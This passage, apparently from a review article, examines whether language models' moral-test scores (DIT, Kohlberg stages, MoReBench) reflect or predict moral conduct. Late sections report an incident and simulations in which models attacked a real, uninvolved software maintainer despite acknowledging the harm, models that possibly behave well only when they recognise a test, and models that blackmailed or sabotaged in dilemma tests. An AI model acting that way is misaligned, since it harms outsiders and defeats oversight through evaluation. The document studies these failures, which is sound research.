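| ChatGPT 4o | 59.4 | 57.9 | Not tested | Han and Chua |
| ChatGPT 5 | 63.8 | 64.3 | Not tested | the same |
| Claude 4 | 63.0 | 65.8 | Not tested | the same |
| Claude 4.1 | 57.6 | 58.7 | Not tested | the same |

The preprint's P scores probably come from one attempt by each chatbot, because all seven are even numbers. A single complete attempt always gives an even score, since each of the 50 ranking points on the DIT-2 is worth 2 per cent. Averages over several attempts would probably have included some odd numbers or fractions.

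The lower scores are hard to interpret because each model took the test only once. ChatGPT-3.5's 18 is below the average for random answers, but random answers would often score that low. The 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, had averaged nearly 40 on the official DIT-1 stories. It's unlikely that a chatbot with much the same underlying model gave principles less than half as much weight, so the difference probably comes from the way it took the test.

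Chatbots that scored higher on the DIT-2 also tended to do better on the school leaders' test. The correlation is about .89, largely because ChatGPT-3.5 came last on both. Without it, the correlation drops to about .64, which could easily be chance with six chatbots. Grok ranked principles slightly higher than ChatGPT-4 did but agreed less often with the experts about running a school.

Han and Chua gave the chatbots three prompts for each story, asking for a decision, then ratings, then rankings. All four answered the DIT-2 story about the dying patient and the painkiller, although most of the 2023 models had refused a similar story in DIT-1. Every run of every chatbot came out as type 7, which indicates a firm preference for principles.

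Newer versions didn't always score higher. ChatGPT 5 scored 4.4 points above ChatGPT 4o, but Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 points below Claude 4. Han and Chua suggest that changes in architecture and training explain the differences, but their study can't test this. ChatGPT 5 also gave the least weight to personal interest, averaging 14.8, compared with 20.6 for Claude 4 and 22.4 for Claude 4.1, though their text states the reverse at one point.

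Each chatbot's three schema scores add up to exactly 100, so unless the scoring left some items out, the chatbots gave no ranking points to the nonsense or anti-establishment items. The medical students in Illinois gave these items about 4 per cent of their points.

The published standard deviations of the P scores are small, from 1.1 to 2.9 points. But no ten even numbers have an average of 57.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14, the figures for Claude 4.1, and the figures for the two versions of ChatGPT are impossible for the same reason. All three sets of figures would fit five whole numbers, so Han and Chua may have averaged the runs in pairs before calculating the standard deviations. If so, the averages are still right, but the standard deviations for single runs are about 40 per cent higher than the published ones.

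Other researchers have had people or models assign Kohlberg stages to written answers instead of scoring rankings. *EMNLP* (2025) asked models including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1 to respond as a teacher facing dilemmas at school, and used written guidelines to assign each answer to one of the six stages. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave six dilemmas to 13 models and classed 86 per cent of the answers as stage 5 or 6. These stages can't be converted into P scores, because the models had to produce arguments and not just choose them.

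ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.1, which came out in August 2025, seem to be the newest models with published DIT scores. Their makers have since released much more capable models, but nobody appears to have published DIT results for any model released in 2026.

### Why did GPT-4o score both 44 and 59?

GPT-4o's P score on the same test was 44 in the preprint and 59.4 in Han and Chua's study. The difference is larger than the ten-point gain students typically make over four years of college.

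The difference between the two studies' scores probably isn't just luck. Even if single runs had a standard deviation of about 4 points, as they would if Han and Chua averaged them in pairs, a score of 44 would be nearly four standard deviations below GPT-4o's average. That would be extremely unusual if both studies had tested the same system in the same way.

A change to the system could explain part of the 15-point gap. Companies often update a chatbot without changing its name, and Han and Chua kept their testing to one week for that reason. When Tanmay and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT that were seven months apart, the later one scored about 5 points lower on the eight dilemmas, which is a much smaller change than 15 points.

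Small differences in procedure could matter as much. Asking for ratings before rankings encourages a model to rank the items it just rated highly, whereas asking for everything at once might not. Text left over from an earlier story could also influence the next answer, as King's letter did. The order of the items could also be a cause if neither study shuffled them. Han and Chua followed the official instructions and don't mention shuffling.

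GPT-4o's P scores were far apart in the two studies, but its N2 scores differed by less than 3 points, at 55.1 in the preprint and 57.9 in Han and Chua's study. N2 combines the rankings with the difference between the ratings of principled and self-interested items, so GPT-4o must have separated the two kinds of item more sharply in its ratings in the preprint. There, it rated principled items well above self-interested ones but put them in its top four less often than those ratings would suggest. The studies therefore differ mostly in the last step, choosing and ordering four items, which is also where a researcher could most easily misread a reply.

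Finding the cause would require running both procedures many times on one fixed version of a model, changing one thing at a time. Until that is done, comparisons between studies are unreliable. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 72 and Claude 4's 63 come from different studies, and the gap between them is smaller than the gap between GPT-4o's two scores, so it is not evidence that the newer Claude gives less weight to principles.

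### Are models at graduate-student level?

Tanmay and colleagues compared GPT-4's score with those in the 1990 manual, where groups of graduate students average between 53 and 63. By that standard, GPT-4's 55.7 is at graduate level and GPT-4o's 44 is at college level. But the 2025 preprint gives a typical range of 38.5 to 42.3 for graduate-level participants, and both models' scores are above that range.

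The lower range fits better with other recent results. In Gungordu and colleagues' norms, people similar in age and education to the final-year dental students in Adelaide averaged 36.1. But the new medical students in Illinois averaged 50.6 before starting any graduate training. Some undergraduates also score about as high as the recent graduate range. In Gustavus Adolphus College's *Wabash National Study of Liberal Arts Education*, first-year students averaged 37.5 in autumn 2006 and 41.4 the following spring.

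The next table shows the estimated share of each group that would score below each of two chatbot results. The estimates assume that people's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is close to what most studies find.

| Human group | Average P score | Share scoring below 44 (GPT-4o in the preprint) | Share scoring below 63.8 (ChatGPT 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year college students, spring 2007 | 41.4 | 57% | 93% |
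| Graduate-level participants, recent range | 38.5 to 42.3 | 55 to 64% | 92 to 95% |
| New medical students, Illinois | 50.6 | 33% | 81% |
| Graduate students, 1990 manual | 53 to 63 | 10 to 27% | 52 to 76% |

ChatGPT 5 scored above the average for every group here. By the recent norms, "graduate-student level" understates its score. GPT-4o scored lower, and whether it did better or worse than most graduate students depends on the norms used.

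Comparisons of N2 scores can favor the models even more. The four chatbots in Han and Chua's study had N2 scores between 58 and 66, about twice the average of 30.0 in Salisbury University's *SP19 GULLWeek DIT2 Ethical Reasoning Report*. But the Salisbury students, some of whom were past their first year, scored below the average for first-year students in the national norms. The reliability of their answers was also lower than usual, at .66, which may mean that some of them weren't trying very hard.

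All these comparisons are somewhat unfair to people, because careless answers pull human averages down towards the random baseline. The norms would probably be higher if everyone paid attention. A chatbot processes the last item as thoroughly as the first, which may explain some of its lead over the average graduate student.

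## Do the models' scores reflect moral reasoning?

A chatbot that outscores most graduates on the DIT may be weighing the considerations much as a thoughtful person would. It could also get the same score in simpler ways, most obviously by having seen the test before.

A model's training data almost certainly includes psychology textbooks that explain Kohlberg's stages and discuss the Heinz story. If the model has learned the favoured answers from them, its score partly reflects memory, a problem researchers call contamination. Tanmay and colleagues had to buy the full DIT-1 from the University of Alabama, but individual stories and items have appeared in print for decades.

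The best check for memorised answers is the team's four new dilemmas. GPT-4 did as well on these as on the official stories, and ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat did better. Models that had memorised answers should have done better on the official stories, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the 2023 scores. It is harder to rule out for the chatbots that researchers tested in 2025, which took only the official DIT-2. The new dilemmas would no longer be a reliable check either, since the 2023 paper prints them in an appendix and newer models may have trained on them.

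Testing with new stories also can't rule out that a model is familiar with the theory in general. A model whose training data covered Kohlberg thoroughly might recognize a stage 5 item in a story that was new to it, as a psychology student would.

### Order, wording and the answer "no"

Each model's score on a single dilemma varied a lot across Tanmay and colleagues' 48 shuffled versions. Most of that variation must have come from the order of the items and decisions, which shouldn't matter to anyone who has read them all. Averaging over the versions removes most of this effect, but eight item orders aren't enough to put each of the twelve items in every position.

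The labels on the options can affect models' answers as much as the order does. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as calling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from MINT, a research group at the Australian National University, describes a study of 20 models in which even the best gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

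The most thorough study of wording is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Nine of these set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, and the models' answers were more altruistic than people's. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. In these, the models usually favoured doing nothing, more strongly than people did. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), this happened whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

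In the second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. People showed no such tendency. This bias means a model's advice could change with the wording. If a nurse asks a chatbot about a careless colleague, "Should I report her?" and "Should I keep quiet?" describe the same choice, so anyone who answers no to one should answer yes to the other. Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit.

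Not all models have the bias towards "no". In a preprint of the study, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as an exception. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports a test in which OpenAI's o1-mini answered the trolley problem 1,000 times. The problem asks whether to pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several, and o1-mini's answer was yes 99.2 per cent of the time. When saving the group meant pushing a man off a footbridge, its answer was yes only 40 per cent of the time. However, these are among the most famous examples in philosophy, so a model may well have a stock answer to them.

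A habit of saying "no" wouldn't directly change a P score, because the score doesn't depend on what the respondent decides, but it would make the score harder to interpret. Someone who decides by weighing considerations should reach the same decision however the question is phrased. If a model's decision changes with the phrasing, the considerations it ranks highest may have little influence on that decision.

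### Training that rewards principled language

To turn a newly trained language model into a chatbot, companies usually train it further to produce the kinds of answers that people or another model rate highly. When people give the ratings, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters probably like answers that mention rights, dignity and avoiding harm, and such answers sound a lot like Kohlberg's stages 5 and 6.

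Tanmay and colleagues suspected that either GPT-4's training data, most likely the feedback data, contained many examples of postconventional reasoning, or the ability had emerged by itself. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data, so they couldn't tell which.

There is good evidence that this stage of training can change a model's moral answers. In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the model before any such training, the ordinary chatbot version, and a version called Centaur that other researchers trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". Training the model to give answers that people like seems to have made its moral advice less consistent.

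But that experiment didn't measure principled language. None of the DIT studies described here tested the same model before and after chatbot training, so they can't show whether that training raises DIT scores.

### Moral ventriloquism

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, by Aryan Kasat, Smriti Singh and colleagues, makes the fullest case that models have learned only to sound principled. The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz and the drug, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They posed each dilemma in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other models then assigned each of the more than 600 written answers to one of Kohlberg's stages.

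| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human figure, according to Kasat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Larger models tended to score higher, but all 13 averaged between 5.00 and 6.00. Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17. The wording of the prompt made no statistically significant difference, with averages of 5.20 for the direct question, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the moral philosopher. But the 0.41 gap between the direct question and the moral philosopher is bigger than the published standard deviations for either kind of prompt, so "no effect" may be too strong. Every version of the prompt still produced mostly stage 5 and 6 answers.

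Most models' choices broadly matched the reasons they gave, but some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest for three mid-sized models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) and smallest for two large models with extra training in reasoning.

Kasat and colleagues argue that if models developed moral reasoning, their stages should rise substantially with model size, vary from one dilemma to another and come to resemble those of human adults. They found none of this, so they propose a hypothesis they call "moral ventriloquism", in which training gives a model the phrases of a mature moral thinker without the development that normally produces them.

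### How well does the evidence support it?

The comparison with people is the weakest part. The human figures are round numbers, and the table gives no source for them. Kasat and colleagues say elsewhere that their human baseline comes from the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about whom a driverless car should spare, which didn't sort anyone's reasons into Kohlberg's stages. Adults rarely reach stage 5 or 6 in Kohlberg's interview, but they answer aloud and trained coders score them. The models wrote answers of about 200 to 400 words on average, and other models judged them. In a fair comparison, people would answer the same six dilemmas and the same judges would assess their answers.

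The three judges (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3) may share the weakness the researchers were looking for, because they are chatbots that went through much the same kind of training as the models they judged. If that training links talk of dignity with moral maturity, a judge could put an answer at stage 5 for its vocabulary alone. Kasat and colleagues find it reassuring that the judges assigned similar stages on average (5.35 to 5.47), but judges can have the same average while disagreeing about individual answers, and a shared bias would make them agree anyway.

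Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The shares in the table imply an average stage of about 5.1, but the mean of the 13 models' averages is about 5.4. A breakdown by model shows stage 4 answers from only two models, making up about 11 per cent of each one's answers. That would be less than 2 per cent of all answers, not the published 10 per cent. If the breakdown is right, the share at stages 5 and 6 is closer to 98 per cent than to the published 86.

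The researchers also rely heavily on consistency. They report that every model had an intraclass correlation above .90 across the six dilemmas, and conclude that the models respond in the same way to quite different problems. This statistic compares the differences between subjects with the differences among several measurements of each subject. The main text describes it as a separate figure for each model, but the calculation in the appendix treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, which gives one figure for the whole group.

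The second calculation wouldn't support the conclusion. A high figure would mean that the models keep the same relative positions from dilemma to dilemma, but all of them could still reason at a lower stage about stolen food than about the trolley. A caption adds to the confusion by describing DeepSeek V3.1's consistency as "notably low".

Even if the models' stages were steady, that could be a sign of settled principles. Rest's group found that people who had consolidated one schema also answered more consistently across stories, and nobody takes this as evidence that they weren't reasoning. The models' choices also varied by dilemma. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed it in the doctor's dilemma. GPT-4's P scores differed widely from story to story, so the DIT doesn't show a fixed level of principle either.

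The mismatch between the models' reasons and choices could be more informative, because it needs no comparison with people. But finding a mismatch requires assigning a stage to the choice, and in Kohlberg's theory only reasons have stages. Kasat and colleagues seem to have treated breaking the rule as the principled choice. If so, they could count a model as mismatched for telling the doctor to be truthful because the patient has a right to know, even though that reason fits the choice.

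Finally, the study can't show that chatbot training is responsible, because it apparently included no model without that training. The closest to a control is Qwen3-30B Coder, a model specialised for programming. Kasat and colleagues say it had a sparser moral vocabulary and a lower average stage than comparable general models. The vocabulary result fits their hypothesis, but the model's average stage was 5.33, higher than that of six of the other twelve models. One of those six, the similar-sized Qwen3-32B, had the lowest average of all.

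Kasat and colleagues concede several of these points. They say that their evidence about training is correlational, that the judges may respond to rhetoric, and that human coders should check the results. They also acknowledge that the argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what companies train chatbots to say, and they accept that no study of outputs alone can establish whether a model reasons morally. Still, they show fairly convincingly that chatbots of all sizes write about dilemmas in postconventional language, so a high stage is poor evidence that a chatbot reasons well about morality rather than just writing fluently about it.

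### Does it matter how a model learned?

People learn moral language from others too. Parents praise children for giving good reasons, and ethics teachers give better marks to students who mention autonomy. If a dental student learns from a teacher to ask whether a patient has really consented, we don't usually say the student is only imitating. Even if the ventriloquism hypothesis is right that models lack the "underlying developmental trajectory" of mature reasoning, a model that skipped Kohlberg's stages could still be good at recognising which considerations matter.

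In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University and the Australian National University, distinguishes analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them). He thinks that models have a good deal of analytical competence and are probably already better at moral reasoning than the median person. If he's right, a high DIT score may reflect a real skill, even if it is weak evidence about conduct.

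Much of the disagreement is about what moral competence means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses. In the weaker sense, moral competence means identifying and evaluating morally relevant considerations and producing judgments that suit the context. The stronger sense also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and the overview denies that current models are competent in this sense. The DIT doesn't test for most of these additional requirements in people either. Emler's students, for example, could earn points for arguments they didn't hold.

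Even in the weaker sense, though, a model could sound competent without being so, by imitating reasoning without genuine understanding. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They recommend adversarial tests, which look for cases where an imitation would fail. Kasat and colleagues suggest one kind, a dilemma in which the grandest-sounding answer supports the wrong action. A model that had learned only the phrases should choose that answer.

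### Finding the considerations

The DIT is an easy test for an imitator because it supplies the considerations, and in real life nobody hands us the list.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that most moral test cases spare the test-taker some of the reasoning by leaving out irrelevant details, using loaded words such as "steal" and "lie", and ending with a clear choice. The researchers therefore asked models to find the morally relevant features of a case themselves, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information they would need. Finding the relevant features tests what Rest called sensitivity.

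In their first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 published cases. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. Four models did significantly better than the public at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any of the five tasks. The best, GPT-4o, had an advantage equivalent to winning about 58 per cent of its comparisons with a human answer.

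The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases, with the loaded language removed and irrelevant details added. Three models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest, from winning about 53 per cent of comparisons to about 41 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash won about 45 per cent and DeepSeek about 47. The other three models, including GPT-4o, did about as well as the public. No model differed significantly from the public at explaining reasons or drawing conclusions.

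This suggests that scores on tidy test cases overstate some models' ability, but the drop is modest and the noise may not have caused it. The two experiments used different cases and different judges, so the second set may have been harder for models in some other way. GPT-4o also helped to rewrite the new cases, which might have favoured it. The researchers compared each model's first attempt with the best human answer to each case, which they picked by hand, so the human standard was higher than that of an ordinary person.

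The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than the public on any task. Philosophers may really be no better at everyday dilemmas. Or the judges, who had no special training, may have preferred answers that were clear and pleasant to read, which would make the models' scores doubtful too.

Lazar, a co-author, has since run a larger study of 1,000 cases, adding irrelevant details, distracting passages or a surrounding chat to each. Capable models picked out much the same features with the distractions as without them, but the distractions completely disrupted a very small model's answers. Because this study tested the same cases with and without distractions, it is better evidence about noise than the 2025 experiment. But it compares each model with itself, so a model that missed the same important feature both times would still look robust. Lazar acknowledges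 that the test may not be hard enough to reveal differences between good models.

### Marking the reasoning against a list

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, instead had 53 experts in moral philosophy write down what a good answer should contain. The test has 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, for example about whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to act, for example by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per scenario, and weighted each from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential.

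The model receives only the scenario. Another model then checks the first model's "thinking trace", the working it writes before its final answer, against each criterion. This is safer than asking the judge for a Kohlberg stage, because each criterion is specific and the researchers compared the judge's decisions with those of human experts. The judge still made a fair number of mistakes.

| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied by 14 models | Lowest and highest |
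|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% and 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% and 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% and 65.1% |
| Giving useful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0% and 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% and 85.5% |

The paper's text gives lower averages for some of these, including 41.5 per cent for weighing considerations, where the individual models' results average 47.9 per cent.

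When models have to produce the considerations themselves, even those that rank principles near the top of the DIT list often leave out about half of what an expert would want. Weighing the considerations was the hardest part and the one that most resembles reasoning. The high figure for avoiding harm is less impressive than it looks, since a model can meet a criterion against harmful advice just by leaving such advice out.

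Some of the missing half may reflect how much a model writes down. In several families of models, the smallest or middle-sized one scored highest, apparently because smaller models spell out more steps. For models such as GPT-5, whose makers keep the full trace private, the researchers could mark only a summary. A terse summary could partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied only 26.9 per cent of the criteria about weighing considerations. Scores for the thinking also matched those for the final answers only loosely, correlating at .47 after a correction for length and .21 without it. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

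Lazar's main objection is that nobody knows what a good human score would be. Chiu and colleagues provide a partial answer. To check the criteria, they had experts write answers of about 500 words to 30 of the scenarios. The answers meant to be of high quality averaged 0.53 and 0.55, depending on which conclusion they argued for. The published formula runs from −1 to 1, so these answers would have satisfied about 77 per cent of the criteria by weight. But the paper's text describes a scale from 0 to 100. If the experts' scores are really 53 and 55 on that scale, the best models, which Lazar puts at around 60 to 70, scored higher than the experts.

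Lazar's group also asked models, instead of experts, to write the marking criteria. Scores against these criteria rose as high as 89 per cent. This may simply be because models tend to think of the same things. But scores also improved significantly when the group removed ambiguities from the human-written criteria, so some of the apparent failures were probably faults in the marking.

A model that can list the right considerations for each case may still contradict itself from one case to the next. To test this, Lazar's group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing more of something that matters than the one before, and had models choose between each rung and a set of unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose the higher rungs more often. The best models followed this order 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a model without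 chatbot training. That difference would be hard to explain if the chatbots had learned only moral vocabulary, though they still broke the order in at least a fifth of cases.

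## Do the models' scores predict what they do?

No published study appears to correlate a language model's DIT score with its conduct. The DIT studies of models record only their answers, and this includes the study in which Han gave ChatGPT the behavioural DIT. The nearest evidence comes from other questionnaires, from tests of models working as agents (carrying out long tasks with little supervision), and from attempts to train models to behave better.

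### Questionnaire scores and ordinary tasks

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use with people, on sexism, racism and morality. The morality questionnaire is meant to measure how much weight someone gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The models then did everyday tasks in which the same attitudes might show. They wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving house, and gave advice on 227 moral dilemmas.

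To check reliability, the researchers asked the same questions in slightly different forms. The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the 17 models.

| Questionnaire | Question reworded | Answer options in reverse order | Punctuation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 57% | 65% | 92% |
| Racism | 62% | 62% | 89% |
| Morality | 63% | 58% | 88% |

Rewording changed many of the models' answers, but most models were about as consistent as the 144 people who took both versions. Reversing the options, which shouldn't matter, changed more than a third of the answers. Some of these changes were probably small, since a move from "somewhat agree" to "slightly agree" counts as a change. Jung and colleagues call the overall reliability moderate.

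Scores on the different questionnaires were also related to one another roughly as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47). Models with higher scores for valuing authority tended to score higher on the protective kind of sexism (.43), and those with higher scores for valuing fairness tended to score lower on the hostile kind (−.37). With only 17 models, none of these correlations is quite large enough to rule out chance by the usual standard, but all three are in the expected direction.

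The scores did not predict behaviour. Among the 16 models that could do the tasks, scores correlated weakly and positively with behaviour at best, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women full of words about warmth and kindness.

A test can be reliable, meaning that it keeps giving the same result, and still fail to predict anything. In an extreme case, Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, gave the same answers to the racism questionnaire when the punctuation changed, but every answer changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. It was probably picking options by their position.

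Jung and colleagues suggest that, in larger models, direct questions trigger safety training. A chatbot's training discourages it from agreeing with an item such as "Women are too easily offended", which is obviously about sexism, but a request for a reference letter has no such obvious connection. The questionnaire may therefore consistently measure whether a model recognises a sensitive question.

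The behavioural measures also have problems. The researchers counted stereotyped words in the letters, but their published list of "communal" words includes "her" and not "his", so ordinary pronoun use would make letters about women look more stereotyped. The models hardly differed on the moral dilemmas. For instance, the share of advice that favoured fairness ranged only from 59 to 71 per cent, which leaves little variation for a questionnaire to predict.

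The models differed a lot in the neighbourhoods they recommended. Larger models usually steered Black users towards poorer areas more than smaller ones did, although they tended to have lower racism scores. But a small model may lack information about which areas are poor, and a model that picks areas at random will treat everyone alike. Larger models probably have more information about both the areas and the acceptable answers, which could by itself produce a negative correlation between racism scores and steering. With 16 models, a correlation also has a margin of error of about .5 either way, so the study can't rule out a link as weak as the human one, but it does show that a good score doesn't guarantee fair treatment.

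### Asking about the behaviour itself

General questionnaires predict specific acts poorly in people too, so perhaps the questions were too broad. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were going to test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. The three tasks tested risk-taking, honesty about confidence, and giving in to other people's opinions. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers correlated with behaviour at .40 on average, which is about as high as in people. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing about how the models behaved.

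In separate conversations, the link disappeared for giving in to others but partly remained for honesty. A model that can see its earlier answers may simply stay consistent with them. Predicting a model's conduct from its DIT score is harder, because the score comes from a questionnaire about a famine and the conduct occurs in a different task and a different conversation.

More specific questions don't always predict behavior better. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a 2026 study of 25 models, built scenarios directly from the statements in its questionnaires, but the models' questionnaire answers still predicted their choices in the scenarios poorly.

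Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values that ten models endorsed on a questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit. The two sets of priorities correlated at .32 for the models and .41 for 47 people. The gap between endorsed values and choices therefore isn't unique to models, although choosing an option in a written scenario is still very different from acting. The ten models also made almost identical choices, with correlations of .99 or more between every pair, so there was little difference between them for any questionnaire to predict.

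### Harmful acts during a security test

A more serious gap between answers and actions appeared at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer during a cybersecurity exercise. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and the attempt caused no real-world harm. The conditions were unusual because AISI gives models access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters to find out what they can do, according to its *Incident Report*.

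In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in a simulation. They added more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. An explicit note not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

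Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where their answers acknowledged the harm. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. Only three models, including Mythos 5, clearly showed the gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was part of the simulation, for reasons that didn't support that conclusion. Its clearly invalid arguments always favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They think it was probably driven by training that rewards finishing tasks, but couldn't check because they had no access to the training data.

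Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In Rest's terms, this looks partly like a failure of moral sensitivity. A direct question or a DIT item points out the harm, but during a long task the model has to think of it unprompted.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 new simulated exercises.

| Model | Runs in which it carried an attack to the final stage | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
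|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Newer Claude models, such as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did much better than Mythos 5. But they were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing whether they would stay within their limits. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

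A low attack rate can mislead in other ways. GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage, but this was mainly because of practical difficulties. In the re-created incident, where models took over just as Mythos 5 was about to attack, both GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 often went ahead with the attack. A model that rarely starts something harmful may still continue it once it is under way.

All this evidence comes from one incident and simulations of similar exercises, in a field where breaking into systems is the assigned job. We can't infer from it how often models ignore their own moral judgments in other work, such as booking travel or answering medical questions.

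### Training a model to pass the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to correct misbehavior in older Claude models by training them on cases similar to the tests in which they had misbehaved. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Models from several companies had behaved badly in earlier experiments of this kind, although *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, notes that they did well on ordinary tests of safety and judgment.

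The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training material | Amount | Rate of harmful acts on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
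| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Giving reasons helped far more than showing good behaviour alone. But training on cases like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on ethical advice did best in those audits, with much less training material. Its training conversations were quite unlike the test, because the user was the one tempted to break a rule and the model only gave advice.

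Training a model to talk well about other people's dilemmas changed how it acted when it faced dilemmas itself. But the effect depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful acts was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on documents about the constitution. Models that gave better answers to open questions about its values also tended to blackmail less. This result comes closest to showing that a moral test can predict conduct. But the same training could have improved both the answers and the behaviour, so the link might not hold for models that other companies train differently.

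These results are a reason not to train a model to do well on the DIT. The DIT-2 has only 60 items, and a model could learn which ones earn points without changing how it handles anything else. Its score would rise, but the company could no longer learn much from it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for narrow faults, such as a particular trick that gets round a model's safeguards. But a model's rankings of considerations about Mustaq and the hoarded food are useful only as a sample of something broader.

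The same applies to any fixed moral test, including one that measures actions. A company could avoid most of the problem by training on different material and using the test only to check the result. It would still need new cases from time to time, because repeatedly choosing whichever version of a model scored highest would gradually fit the model to the test, even without training on it.

### How the gap differs from the human one

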